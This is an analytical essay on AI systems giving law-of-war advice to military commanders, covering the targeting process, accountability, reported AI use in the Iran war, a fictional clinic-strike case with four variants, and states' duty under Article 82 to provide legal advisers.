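# AI Legal Advice to Military Commanders and the Diffusion of Accountability

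## How legal advice enters a military decision

Legal advisers tell the military commanders who order attacks what the law of war permits. This law, also called international humanitarian law or the law of armed conflict, governs how armed forces may fight. The advisers are usually lawyers in uniform, known in the United States as judge advocates, or JAGs. Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires states to have such advisers available. Armed forces have begun to use artificial intelligence (AI) for part of the advisers' work, such as looking up rules and drafting assessments. An AI legal adviser is a system whose output states what the law permits or requires in an operation, or whose users treat the output as if it did.

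An AI system that gives legal advice cannot stand trial or be demoted. When its advice is wrong, or when it is right and a commander ignores it, somebody else has to answer for the result. That could be the commander, the lawyer who signed off, the soldiers who fired, the state, or the company that supplied the software. Diffusion of accountability occurs when so many contributors share a decision that each one's part is too small, or too hard to prove, for anyone to answer for it. Armed forces had this problem before AI, because a strike passes from analyst to legal adviser to commander to the person who fires.

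### The steps of a planned strike

Writers on targeting mostly use American doctrine as their reference. Its main text, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), describes six phases that run from the commander's objectives to an assessment of the results and may overlap. To show the lawyer's part, the process for a single building can be described in seven steps: nomination, intelligence check, estimate of civilian harm, legal assessment, approval, execution and review.

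A strike begins when an analyst identifies a possible target, such as a building that seems important to the enemy, and opens an electronic target folder. The folder is a set of linked pages for the intelligence, planning data and legal material on that target. A subordinate command, a national agency or the commander's own staff can then nominate the target for attack. Software now does some of the work of identifying targets. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reported for CNN in 2026 that tools such as Anthropic's model Claude had sifted satellite and signals data in the Iran war to flag possible targets for American commanders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had warned in 2018 against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

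Staff add to the folder as the target moves through the later steps, and condense it into a short brief for the planners. Van Hoofstat (2017) gives an example in a set of training slides: an enemy headquarters, a Mk-82 bomb, the aim of weakening the enemy's command, an estimate of "D:250, N:12" (presumably casualties by day and by night), and the condition "Night time attack only". If a planner overlooked that condition and scheduled the attack for daytime, the expected casualties would rise from 12 to 250.

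The intelligence check follows the nomination and has two parts. One is vetting, in which intelligence agencies examine whether the target is what its nominators think it is. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target because that would overwhelm the agencies. They reserve it for targets that analysts could easily mistake for something else or that may have both civilian and military uses. The agencies' answer does not bind the commander, and its purpose is "not to reduce or share in the risk of a strike", so the commander still bears the risk after the analysts have contributed their knowledge.

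In validation, a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the orders that limit when forces may fire. The intelligence staff also maintain a no-strike list of places such as hospitals, schools and embassies. A commander who wants to attack a place on that list must first have it taken off.

Trained and certified staff then estimate the civilian harm, using the method set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *CJCSI 3160.01B* (2015). American doctrine rules out a decision on numbers alone, but a case with a high enough estimate goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a 2022 Pentagon programme that also called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and a deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration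 ended the programme in 2025. Current and former officials told Allam that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year.

The legal assessment falls to the staff judge advocate, the senior lawyer at a headquarters, or to a lawyer on that officer's staff. This lawyer reviews the choice of target and of the forces that will attack it, and under the doctrine must be "immediately available". In *The Role of the Judge Advocates General and of Judge Advocates*, Baker, Altenburg and colleagues (2025) count about 5,000 military lawyers on active duty, some 0.4 per cent of the force. Those lawyers also draft wills, prosecute and defend service members, and review contracts. A lawyer who assesses a strike relies largely on information that others have put in the target folder. If an analyst was wrong about a building, the legal assessment will rest on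 that error even if its reasoning is sound.

The commander decides whether to accept, reject or change the proposed list of targets. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes targeting as "a command function", to which planners, operators, intelligence staff and lawyers each bring their own expertise. American officers have a saying about the lawyer's role: "JAGs advise; commanders decide". Baker and colleagues add a condition that people who repeat the saying tend to omit, which is that the commander decides between *lawful* options. A commander may reject a lawyer's cautious suggestion in favour of a bolder course that is also legal, but may not choose an illegal one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation at the origin of the Geneva Conventions, likewise writes in *Legal Advisers in Armed Forces* that advisers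 "do not replace military commanders", who keep their responsibility throughout.

The unit carrying out the attack plans its own mission, checks the target's location against the target folder, and watches for changes. If it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack, regardless of who approved it.

These steps apply to a planned strike. The steps are shorter for targets that appear at short notice, and where one aircraft both finds the target and carries the weapon, the Joint Chiefs expect "a much abbreviated coordination and approval process". Lyngaas reports that Michael Kurilla, the retired general who ran US Central Command, said in 2026 that his command had built a system able to strike more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds.

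In doctrine, the last step is combat assessment, which measures whether the attack achieved its purpose. Finding out why a strike hit the wrong people takes a separate inquiry, which someone has to order. On 28 February 2026, an American strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, killing at least 168 children, according to Iranian state media. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) cited three sources who said that the investigation had been with a military command for months while leaders held off on ordering the usual review of the intelligence. When Lyngaas wrote about the strike in the spring, it was still unclear whether AI had contributed to the error.

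### Distinction, proportionality and precautions

Three duties do most of the work in a legal assessment.

Distinction means that attackers may aim only at military targets. Enemy fighters are targets, and so are civilians for as long as they take a direct part in the fighting. An object is a target if both its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Because circumstances change, a correct legal assessment can go out of date. For example, a school can be a lawful target while troops are inside and stop being one once they leave.

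Proportionality prohibits an attack on a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker expects. There is no fixed formula for weighing the two, so reasonable officers can reach different judgements. The test applies to what the commander knew and expected before the strike, so a strike may have been lawful even if it killed many civilians, or unlawful even if by luck it killed nobody.

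Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the weapon and the hour (for example, "Night time attack only"), giving a warning where circumstances allow, and calling the attack off when the facts change. Even close allies arrange these duties differently. NATO (2016) put distinction and the duty to minimise civilian harm in one paragraph of its targeting doctrine, and the United States entered a reservation on the ground that this duty derives from proportionality, not distinction. The disagreement may have little practical effect, but it means that the correct statement of the law depends slightly on whose forces an adviser, human or AI, is advising.

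### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words as if they were interchangeable, and a good deal of confusion about AI in war comes from that.

Responsibility is the broadest of them. A person is responsible for a decision if it was their job to make it, or to help make it well, and they can fairly be praised or blamed for it. A Pentagon official told Lyngaas that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool lies with the human operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The official did not say how that responsibility is divided between the operator and each level of command.

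Accountability means that an identifiable person has to explain a decision and can face consequences for it, such as losing a command, even if no crime was committed. Baker and colleagues write that an American commander is accountable for everything the unit does or fails to do, "regardless of legal advice". Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, reported for Reuters that members of Congress demanded the release of the Pentagon's findings after the Minab school strike. This demand for accountability would have made sense even if every officer involved had acted within the law.

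Liability is narrower still, covering only what a court or another legal body can impose, such as a prison sentence on a person or a duty on a state to pay for the damage. The United States enforces much of the law of war through its own criminal law, chiefly the military's criminal code and a federal statute on war crimes. A criminal conviction generally requires a mental element, meaning the intent, knowledge, recklessness or negligence specified for the particular crime, so a commander can be accountable without being criminally liable. A commander who kills civilians while relying on false but believable intelligence may have to explain the strike to a board of inquiry, and may never command again, without having committed any crime. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told Lyngaas that the Minab investigators would ask whether it was reasonable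 to rely on the intelligence and on the output of any AI system behind it.

Soldiers often use "command responsibility" to mean a commander's general accountability for the unit, but in criminal law it means a superior's liability for failing to prevent or punish subordinates' crimes.

### The clinic, an invented example

The following case is fiction. A colonel approves a strike on a clinic in which enemy fighters store rockets. An AI assistant drafted the legal assessment. A major, the legal adviser on duty, read the draft and signed it, along with 39 others in the same shift. If the shift lasted twelve hours and the major took no breaks, each assessment got eighteen minutes. (At that rate, a headquarters that struck a thousand separately assessed targets a day would need 25 such shifts every day.)

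As Chatham House explains, a civilian medical facility has the general protection of any civilian object, and it also has special protection if it meets the definition in Additional Protocol I. The rockets may turn the clinic into a military objective, which would end its general protection. The special protection is harder to lose. Under Article 13 of the Protocol, it ends only if someone uses the clinic for acts harmful to the enemy, outside its humanitarian work, and a warning from the attacker goes unheeded. The warning must set a reasonable time limit where appropriate, which gives the staff a chance to remove the rockets or evacuate the patients. The colonel's state has ratified the Protocol. The United States has not, but it is bound by the Geneva Conventions, which contain the same warning rule for civilian hospitals and military medical units.

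The case has four variants.

In Variant A, the assistant's draft deals properly with distinction and proportionality but omits the warning. The major does not notice, the colonel approves, and the aircraft attacks a working clinic without warning. The omission is easy to make. The legal appendix to the 2018 American doctrine states that medical facilities can lose their protection through hostile acts but does not mention the warning there, and its general passage on warnings makes an exception for attacks that depend on surprise. A reader who checked the draft against only those pages would find nothing missing. The Joint Chiefs add that the appendix is no substitute for a lawyer.

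In Variant B, the draft states the law correctly, including the requirement to warn. The colonel's forces issue the warning and the time limit runs out. But the draft relies on an outdated record that shows the building as empty, when patients who could not leave are still inside. The major and the colonel have therefore weighed the military advantage against an expected civilian toll of zero. The Minab strike may turn out to be a case of this type. Lyngaas judged it likely that the commander who approved it had received bad information.

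In Variant C, the strike is over and wounded fighters lie in the open, unable to fight on. The colonel's staff ask the assistant whether the troops may fire on them, and it answers that this would be unlawful. The answer is correct, because the law protects wounded soldiers and civilians as long as they take no further part in the fighting. The colonel overrules the assistant and orders the troops to fire.

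In Variant D, the colonel gives no such order. Instead, soldiers at the site ask the assistant directly whether they may attack the wounded fighters. It answers that they may, no lawyer sees the exchange, and the soldiers fire. The colonel had received earlier reports of the assistant making similar errors but left it in use.

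## What counts as AI legal advice and where it is used

In the clinic case, the assistant drafts an assessment for the major (Variants A and B), answers a question from the colonel's staff (Variant C) and answers soldiers at the site (Variant D). All of these are AI legal advice, meaning output that states or implies that an act is lawful or unlawful. The definition applies whatever the supplier calls the product. It also applies despite a disclaimer at the foot of the screen if a soldier reads "you may attack" and then attacks.

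### Five degrees of advice

The advice comes in degrees, according to how much of the lawyer's judgement the software replaces. For the strike on the clinic, they would look like this:

| What the system does | Its output | Who can catch a mistake before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Finds a rule | The text of Article 13 | The lawyer who applies it |
| Summarises the rules of engagement | One line on medical sites in place of three pages of orders | A lawyer or officer who still reads the three pages |
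| Drafts an assessment for a lawyer | A full legal assessment of the strike | The major, by editing it |
| Gives a lawyer a verdict | "Lawful", perhaps with reasons | The major, by working the question out afresh |
| Gives a commander or soldier a verdict | "You may attack" | Perhaps nobody with legal training |

A good deal can go wrong in finding and summarising rules, even though it may look like clerical work. If a search returns the passage on how clinics lose their protection but not the passage on warnings, the reader is in the same position as the major in Variant A, and the omission carries through to every later step.

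Whether the software's output is a draft or a verdict depends more on the reader than on the software. It is a starting point if the major spends an hour checking it against the target folder. But a major with eighteen minutes and 39 others to sign will usually let its conclusion stand, which in effect makes it a verdict.

A University of Amsterdam research group that studies AI legal assistants expects commanders and operators, as well as lawyers, to use them. They might look up their state's position on a legal question, ask for an assessment of a planned operation, or have a chatbot write the report after an attack, including its legal conclusions. That report, which is the first document an investigator reads, would then contain AI legal advice.

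Some designs build the legal check into the software. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal from November, would turn rules of engagement and the commander's intent into code that a legal officer reviews. For selected kinds of attack, the system could use force only after a "legal interlock" for each designated officer had issued an "allow verdict". A research prototype, *Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (2026), constrains a language model with ten rules of engagement for guarding a checkpoint. One rule limits the model to observing and reporting if noncombatants are suspected to be present, which is stricter than the law of war. Another prevents an operator's instructions from overriding the rules. In such designs, a lawyer can approve the rules once, and the software then applies them to situations the lawyer never sees.

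### When a target list becomes legal advice

A legal opinion tells a commander whether the law permits an attack. A target recommendation covers facts and means, for example that a building is probably a headquarters and an aircraft can reach it in twenty minutes. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, urge people who debate military AI to name the kind of system they have in mind, because a criticism of one kind often doesn't apply to another. By the same reasoning, proof that an army uses AI to pick targets doesn't show that it uses AI to judge whether attacking them is legal.

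The difference blurs once software screens targets on legal grounds. Palantir, the American company behind the Pentagon's main targeting platform, advertised such a product in its brochure *Target Workbench* (2023). Users move each target across a board of columns from identification to execution and can set which approvals a sensitive target needs. The product also connects to no-strike lists. Suppose a planner looks at forty targets on the board and sees no warnings. Nobody has written "these are lawful targets", but the planner has good reason to think the legal filtering is done. If one of the strikes would hit a clinic that opened last year and was never added to the no-strike list, the absence of a warning gives false legal assurance, and the planner has no author to question about it.

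A number can have the same effect. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, includes estimates of civilian harm among the targeting tasks that AI tools support or perform. An estimate of twelve deaths is a forecast, but when it appears on screen beside a limit of fifteen, it implies that the strike is proportionate. *Iran war shows how AI speeds up military 'kill chains'* (Jones and Kinsella, 2026) cites Israeli intelligence sources as saying that Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems accepted up to 100 civilian casualties, and occasionally more, for a strike on one suspected Hamas combatant. If that limit was set in the software, and not just in the orders of the officers using it, then every target on the list had already passed a crude proportionality test, whereas a lawyer would have had to weigh each case separately.

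Even a statement of fact can work as legal clearance. In *AI in the battlefield*, Jonathan Kwik of the Asser Institute, a Dutch centre for international law, imagines an assistant that tells an officer a military objective is clear of civilians because that is what the officer hopes to hear. In fact, a family has just taken shelter there. The assistant has not mentioned the law, but an officer who was only waiting for that answer will take it as permission to attack.

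### Tools built for military lawyers

The clearest example of software meant to advise on strikes, though one of the least developed, is an AI legal assistant from the Pittsburgh company VISIMO. In January 2022, the company announced that it had won a US Air Force contract with the military academy at West Point for the tool (VISIMO, 2022). It would combine language processing with image recognition to help judge advocates analyse targeting packages "quickly and correctly". VISIMO's chief data scientist, Dino Mintas, complained that legal review was still largely manual and called it a bottleneck that endangered American troops. Specialists in the law of war at West Point's Lieber Institute, including Michael Schmitt, advised on the design.

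The contract was a Phase I award, the stage of the small-business programme in which a company tests whether an idea is feasible. VISIMO was then looking for Phase II partners, and it is unclear whether it found them. Trade coverage such as Potomac Officers Club's *VISIMO Lands Air Force Contract to Develop AI Tool for Judge Advocates* relied on the company's own announcement. There is good evidence that the Air Force paid for the idea, but none in these accounts that a lawyer ever used the tool on a real strike.

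In June 2026 the Air Force issued another Phase I call to small companies for judge-advocate AI, titled *Leveraging AI/ML for Optimizing JAG Data, Decision Making, and Military Justice Outcomes*. The software would sort case documents, forecast caseloads and give "rapid advisory responses". Its intended users are the lawyers of the Air Force's Washington district, and the work is mostly military justice, contracting and support to civilian agencies. The call does not mention targeting, and the first prototypes are to run on simulated data.

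Casepoint (2025) announced a five-year contract to provide the Air Force's JAG Corps, which has about 4,400 people, with software that searches documents for material needed in litigation, investigations and information requests. By June 2026 the company was advertising that it could also handle classified data, as DefenseScoop (2026) reported. Lawyers use a tool like this to find evidence and do the legal analysis themselves, so it falls outside the definition of AI legal advice.

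### General chatbots

Soldiers can get legal advice from general-purpose AI tools. In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers generative AI across the armed forces. The Marine Corps adopted it as its standard platform the next month, in the message *Enterprise Generative Artificial Intelligence Availability and Governance*. According to Semper Admin Portal's *GenAI.mil Enterprise Platform*, a Marine Corps guidance page, all Marines and the Corps's civilian staff and contractors may use it on government equipment. The University of Amsterdam group goes further and writes that the US military requires its officers to use it.

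The January message approved the platform for controlled unclassified information, which is sensitive but not secret. (A newer authorisation, received on 29 November 2026, has replaced those terms.) Real target folders are normally classified, so a legal adviser could not properly have pasted one into GenAI.mil under the January rules. But anyone could describe a strike in general terms and ask whether it was legal. In less than a week, the general-purpose chatbot had told a user that a boat strike was unlawful, with no lawyer in between. Above the Law's *Pentagon Unveils New GenAI Platform* (2025) nicknamed the tool "ChatJAG" as a result.

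The Dutch armed forces have their own chatbot, DefGPT. According to the Asser Institute's *Digital yes-men* (2025), it was still being developed in August 2025 to help operators in wartime. The Amsterdam group now describes it as launched. The group calls legal advice an "anticipated" use of such systems, which is a forecast rather than a report of how Dutch officers use DefGPT.

### Maven in the Iran war

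The heaviest documented use of AI in American targeting is through the Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for intelligence and strike planning. The fullest public account, *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws partly on unpublished Palantir documents. Image-recognition models find possible targets in satellite or drone footage and mark them with yellow boxes. The user picks one, compares the available aircraft or missiles by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result, all on the same system. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every American regional command used Maven by March 2026.

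Maven added language models after image recognition. They let users query the data in plain English, and they look for patterns across thousands of detections. Shoker and Dorsey write in *Testing the Limits* that the models helped identify and prioritize targets in Iran.

The Guardian makes the boldest claim about Maven, that it recommends weapons and also "uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike", as relayed in The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*. If that is right, AI legal advice was in use during a war with thousands of strikes.

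Some of the Guardian's description is well supported. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior American officials described Maven identifying top-priority targets and helping to choose the weapons. The legal part of the description has less support. The Decoder's summary gives no source for it and does not explain which rules the software applies or who sees the answer. CSIS found one function that resembles legal work, a "policy library" run by a language model, for determining which intelligence the United States may share with its allies. RUSI's list of seven kinds of targeting task that AI tools perform or support does not include legal review.

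None of this refutes the claim. CSIS took its list of Maven's main capabilities from a Palantir document that was not meant to be complete. Maven also includes a no-code tool for building language-model functions, so a headquarters could have made a legal checker that isn't in any brochure. But a more mundane explanation fits the evidence better, which is that no-strike warnings, approval settings and estimates of civilian harm could together pass for software that evaluates "legal grounds". Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cites a 2024 release in which the Pentagon said Maven helps the chain of command approve strikes. On that reading, Maven gives legal advice in the way a filtered target list does, and the Guardian's wording exaggerates its resemblance to a lawyer.

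It is also hard to establish which language model was involved. At the time, Fortune (2026) noted a Wall Street Journal report that the military had used Anthropic's Claude in the attack on Iran, even though the government had just ordered its agencies to stop working with the company. In June 2026, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, made a sworn declaration about Grok, the model from Elon Musk's company xAI. He stated that Maven had enabled American forces to attack 2,000 separate targets in 96 hours, using more than 2,000 munitions, and he praised the efficiency that the government version of Grok had brought. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up 'kill chain,' not control it* confirmed that the declaration is authentic.

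As a sworn statement from a senior official, Stanley's declaration is strong evidence, but the government filed it to get a lawsuit dismissed. The suit targeted a power plant that supplies the data centres running Grok (C4ISRNET, 2026), so Stanley had reason to stress how much the military needed the model. His account is also hard to reconcile with that of CSIS, in which Anthropic's models had powered Maven's language functions up to then. eWeek's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Helped Direct 2,000 US Strikes in Iran* describes a change from Claude to other suppliers, yet the 96 hours in question were the first four days of the war. Both models may have been running, or the declaration may have presented Maven's results and Grok's merits together without quite linking them.

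An investigator tracing a bad output would need to know which model produced it, and the military may not be able to tell them. After an American airstrike killed a 20-year-old student in February 2024, an official admitted that the military had used AI targeting in the strikes. Jones and Kinsella report that the military now says it has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes.

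### Other armed forces

NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 and used it that year in the exercise Steadfast Duel, which the alliance describes in *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System*. RUSI lists Britain, China, Russia and Ukraine among the countries whose forces use AI in targeting. Australia adopted a defence AI policy in March 2026 that commits its forces to lawful use. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, criticises the country's doctrine for still not settling what standard a soldier must meet when a recommendation comes from AI.

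These accounts cover targeting and general policy. None describes software that assesses whether a strike is lawful, so it is unclear whether any of these forces has it. Armed forces have little reason to publicise such a tool, and an officer who puts a legal question to an ordinary chatbot may leave no public trace.

### The pace of strikes and the lawyer's place in it

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS puts at ten times what was possible before Maven. Shoker and Dorsey count more than 13,000 over the first 38 days, and Stanley (2026) gave Congress a similar figure in May. That averages about 340 a day, so the often-quoted rate of 1,000 a day applies only to the opening of the campaign. After three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate in Al-Monitor (2026).

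If every target needed its own assessment, and every lawyer worked at the same pace as the major in the clinic case, 340 targets would take nine twelve-hour shifts a day. The real workload may have been lighter, because staff can review planned targets long before a war begins. The strike figures do not show how many lawyers took part or how long they had for each target.

In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. If everyone else in the process speeds up that much and the lawyers do not, legal review becomes the bottleneck that Mintas complained of in 2022. AI is already speeding up the factual groundwork. According to a Pentagon report that Shoker and Dorsey discuss, a Maven map layer on civilian surroundings and an assistant called AskSage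 cut the time needed to validate such information by 97 per cent in one exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object that faster validation is not necessarily more accurate. Meanwhile, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered a second "ruthless review" of the JAG Corps.

A human can make the final decision to shoot based on a legal assessment that a machine wrote. This is consistent with the assurance that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, gave in March: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" (quoted by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University). At a congressional hearing in September 2026, witnesses warned that human approval might not be enough to keep control of decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

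Some American proposals would leave more legal judgement to operators and officers. A bill from Senator Adam Schiff would require operators to assess whether AI outputs comply with American and international law, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). In *Empowering Army Leaders*, Major Matthew Smith, an Army lawyer, notes that brigade lawyers are rarely in the tactical command posts that control much of the fighting. He wants to train officers in the law of war well enough that they can act without a legal step between the sensor and the weapon. Smith proposes training rather than software, but a lieutenant with a hard question, no lawyer within reach and a chatbot on a government laptop will be tempted to ask the chatbot.

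## The duty to provide legal advisers

If no lawyer is within reach, a lieutenant who asks a chatbot whether an attack is legal may be doing nothing wrong. But the lieutenant's state has a duty to provide legal advisers, and a chatbot probably does not count as one.

The duty to provide legal advisers became Article 82 of Additional Protocol I in 1977. None of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 contains it. Draper (2010), in *Role of legal advisers in armed forces*, credits Canadian experts with introducing it in the preparatory talks of 1971 to 1973.

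### Article 82, phrase by phrase

The article obliges states to "ensure that legal advisers are available, when necessary, to advise military commanders". The advice covers how to apply the Conventions and the Protocol, and what the troops should learn about them. In *Legal Advisers in the Field during Armed Conflict*, Dinstein (2021) reads "shall ensure" as a firm obligation, and "when necessary" and "at the appropriate level" as leaving states some discretion.

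A state makes an adviser "available" by giving the commander someone to consult. The wording doesn't oblige the commander to ask for advice or follow it. But Dinstein, an Israeli scholar of the law of war, writes that advisers must be ready to warn a commander who hasn't asked for advice, so they need access to the commander and enough rank and experience to do the job.

The phrase "when necessary" lets states decide how much advice to provide. Some post advisers at nearly every level of command, according to the ICRC, and others call on them only in exceptional situations. The ICRC adds that the flexible wording "in no way alters the obligation to create the post". The duty also applies "at all times", so states must arrange for legal advisers in peacetime.

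Each state also chooses the "appropriate level". Dinstein writes that in land warfare this used to be the headquarters of a division or larger formation, but that states increasingly post lawyers to brigades and to smaller units that operate alone. The UK Ministry of Defence's doctrine publication *Legal Support to Joint Operations* (2018) calls legal advice essential at the tactical level too. Small units under fire don't have lawyers with them, and Dinstein doesn't read the article as requiring any.

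So the soldiers in Variant D of the clinic case, who ask the assistant whether they may attack wounded fighters, are probably below the level at which the state must provide a legal adviser. If their state failed them, it failed under the part of Article 82 that deals with instruction, because properly trained soldiers know without asking that they may not shoot the wounded.

In Variants A and B the major is on duty, which satisfies the literal wording of the article. The article sets no minimum time per question, so a state could argue that an adviser with eighteen minutes for each strike is still "available".

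### Which states have the duty

Article 82 binds the states that have ratified the Protocol. Other states may have the same duty under customary law, which arises when states widely follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. The ICRC's study of customary law lists this duty as Rule 141 and applies it to civil wars as well as wars between states. The study finds no such duty for armed groups, though a group's lack of legal advisers doesn't excuse its violations.

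Critics have attacked the study's method more than this rule. EJIL: Talk!'s *The United States' Practical Approach to Identifying Customary Law of Armed Conflict* stresses that custom requires "extensive and virtually uniform practice" out of a sense of legal obligation. *Identifying customary LOAC in practice* (2023) repeats the complaint that the ICRC conflates the practice with the sense of obligation. It also objects that the study relies on an Israeli manual that "does not actually exist", and that the real source is an old training booklet.

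The complaint about method has some merit when applied to Rule 141. An army might employ lawyers simply because they are useful, so counting the armies that have them does not show whether those armies believe they are legally required to. This has hardly mattered so far, because the United States, which rejects many parts of the Protocol, does not object to Article 82, according to Dinstein.

Israel is also not a party to the Protocol. Its military lawyers have unusual power and, according to Dinstein, can in practice veto a commander's decision. An article in the legal journal *JUSTICE* describes them checking the factual claims behind a target as well as the law, in a process that also covers targets selected by AI.

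Israel's Winograd Commission, which investigated the 2006 war with Hezbollah, thought commanders in battle should concentrate on fighting instead of consulting lawyers. Dinstein replies that the lawyers sit at large headquarters, where staff discussions are routine anyway, and that it would be illogical to exclude only the legal ones. He adds that commanders often ask for the advice themselves because they would rather pause briefly than face a long prosecution.

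The doubt about custom would start to matter if a state outside the Protocol withdrew its lawyers and offered software in their place.

### The case for a machine

In 2021 General Mike Murray, then head of the US Army's Futures Command, said that in Afghanistan and Iraq the lawyer had stood at the mapboard with the commander and "always got a say". In a future war, he warned, "you're not going to have 30 seconds to stand around a mapboard". Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports that exercises the previous autumn had cut the time needed to get target data to the artillery from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. Murray didn't say how the Army would fit legal advice into that time, and the speakers after him didn't seem to know either.

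Murray's example of a decision he thought too fast for people was how to stop a swarm of a hundred or more incoming drones. This makes the problem look smaller than it first sounds, because shooting down a drone with nobody in it raises few questions for a lawyer. He still wanted a human in the decision to use lethal force against people.

Counterfire, meaning fire against enemy artillery, is harder because the guns have human crews and may be near houses. Megan Ezekannagha, whose work appears in the Strauss Center's notice *AI and U.S. Army Counterfire Under the Law of War*, argues that AI can speed it up "without departing from existing law of war requirements". If she is right, the commander must answer the same legal questions in less time.

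A second argument concerns communications. Dinstein notes that a headquarters can e-mail legal advice to distant units almost instantly. This assumes that the link works and is safe to use. Smith, the Army lawyer, wants to take the legal step out of the firing sequence because a unit is harder to destroy if it doesn't have to radio a lawyer.

Smith concedes that his plan "stands in contrast" to a Geneva requirement that legal advice be "reasonably accessible". That phrase is not in Article 82 of Additional Protocol I, and the Geneva Conventions themselves have no equivalent article. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, so the conflict he describes would be with a customary rule, if one exists.

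Smith's premises also support using an AI legal adviser. A language model that runs on a laptop needs no radio, so it could serve a platoon, which will never have a lawyer. The state would then offer more advice than Article 82 requires. This use, as an addition below the level where lawyers work, is the best case for an AI legal adviser. But a laptop cut off from the network can still provide the law without receiving new intelligence or changes to the no-strike list. All its records are therefore old, and an outdated record caused the error in Variant B.

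### The case against

The drafters of Article 82 had people in mind in 1977. The ICRC reads the article together with Article 6, under which states train "qualified personnel", and refers to recruiting, training and appointing advisers. This doesn't settle whether advisers must be human, since treaties often outlast the technology of their time. States don't seem to have thought much about such questions. In *State Reliance on AI for Humanitarian Activities in Armed Conflict*, Lewis and Wiheba (2026) are still urging governments to form a view on the related question of whether they may rely on AI for humanitarian work that the law of war regulates.

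An adviser must also be competent. The ICRC requires advisers to be "capable", and Dinstein warns that the average law graduate cannot do the job without further training, which must prepare them for unforeseen circumstances. Knowledge of the rules is the requirement software is most likely to meet.

Questioning the facts is harder. In Variant B the major could have phoned the analyst and asked when anyone last looked inside the building. An assistant could also check the date on the record, perhaps more dependably than a major at the end of a shift, if someone had connected it to the right database and set it up to do so. The major would be more likely to know that the same analyst had been wrong twice that week.

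A human lawyer can also object. A lawyer who thinks a commander is about to order a crime can say so unasked, refuse to sign, and call a more senior lawyer. Some states build this power into their command structure. The ICRC describes advisers who serve under a commander but take overall direction from the defence ministry's legal department. In Variant C, the assistant gives the correct answer, the colonel overrules it, and the matter goes no further. Engineers could make the assistant alert a senior lawyer whenever a commander overrules it, but a human legal adviser would still have to press the objection.

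Finally, an adviser is accountable for the advice. Dinstein thinks a lawyer who wrongly clears a target can be charged as an accomplice to the war crime, and the lawyer may also be bound by professional rules. Someone defending AI advisers could point out that Article 82 exists to prevent violations and doesn't mention punishing advisers. But accountability can also help prevent violations, because having to explain a signature later is one reason a lawyer reads the target folder before signing.

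On balance, a state that had legal software but no human advisers would breach Article 82, even if the software answered legal questions more accurately than most lawyers. A legal adviser's job includes dealing with a commander who doesn't want to listen, and software has no standing to do that.

### Helping an adviser and replacing one

The article doesn't regulate how advisers do their work. The ICRC suggests that defence ministries assemble a library for them, and a tool that searches documents or writes a first draft is a natural extension of that library. The VISIMO project is such a tool, at least as the radio programme Federal Drive presented it. A state that buys one still complies with the article because it keeps its advisers.

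From there, the tool can gradually replace legal advisers without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose it lets one lawyer sign forty assessments in a shift, and the ministry then cuts the number of lawyers to match. The roster still lists a legal adviser at every headquarters, but the software does nearly all of the advising. One practical test is whether the major could explain to the colonel, without the draft, why the strike on the clinic is lawful. In Variant A the major probably could not, because a major who had worked through the reasons would have noticed that the warning was missing.

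### Independence in American law

Legal advice is of little use if the commander can dictate it. American law therefore provides that "no officer or employee of the Department of Defense may interfere with" the independent advice that the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force give their services' leaders. Baker and colleagues list a similar protection for the lawyer who advises the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The Navy's statute, quoted in West's *Safeguarding the Role of America's Military Lawyers* (2026), also protects judge advocates in military units when they advise commanders.

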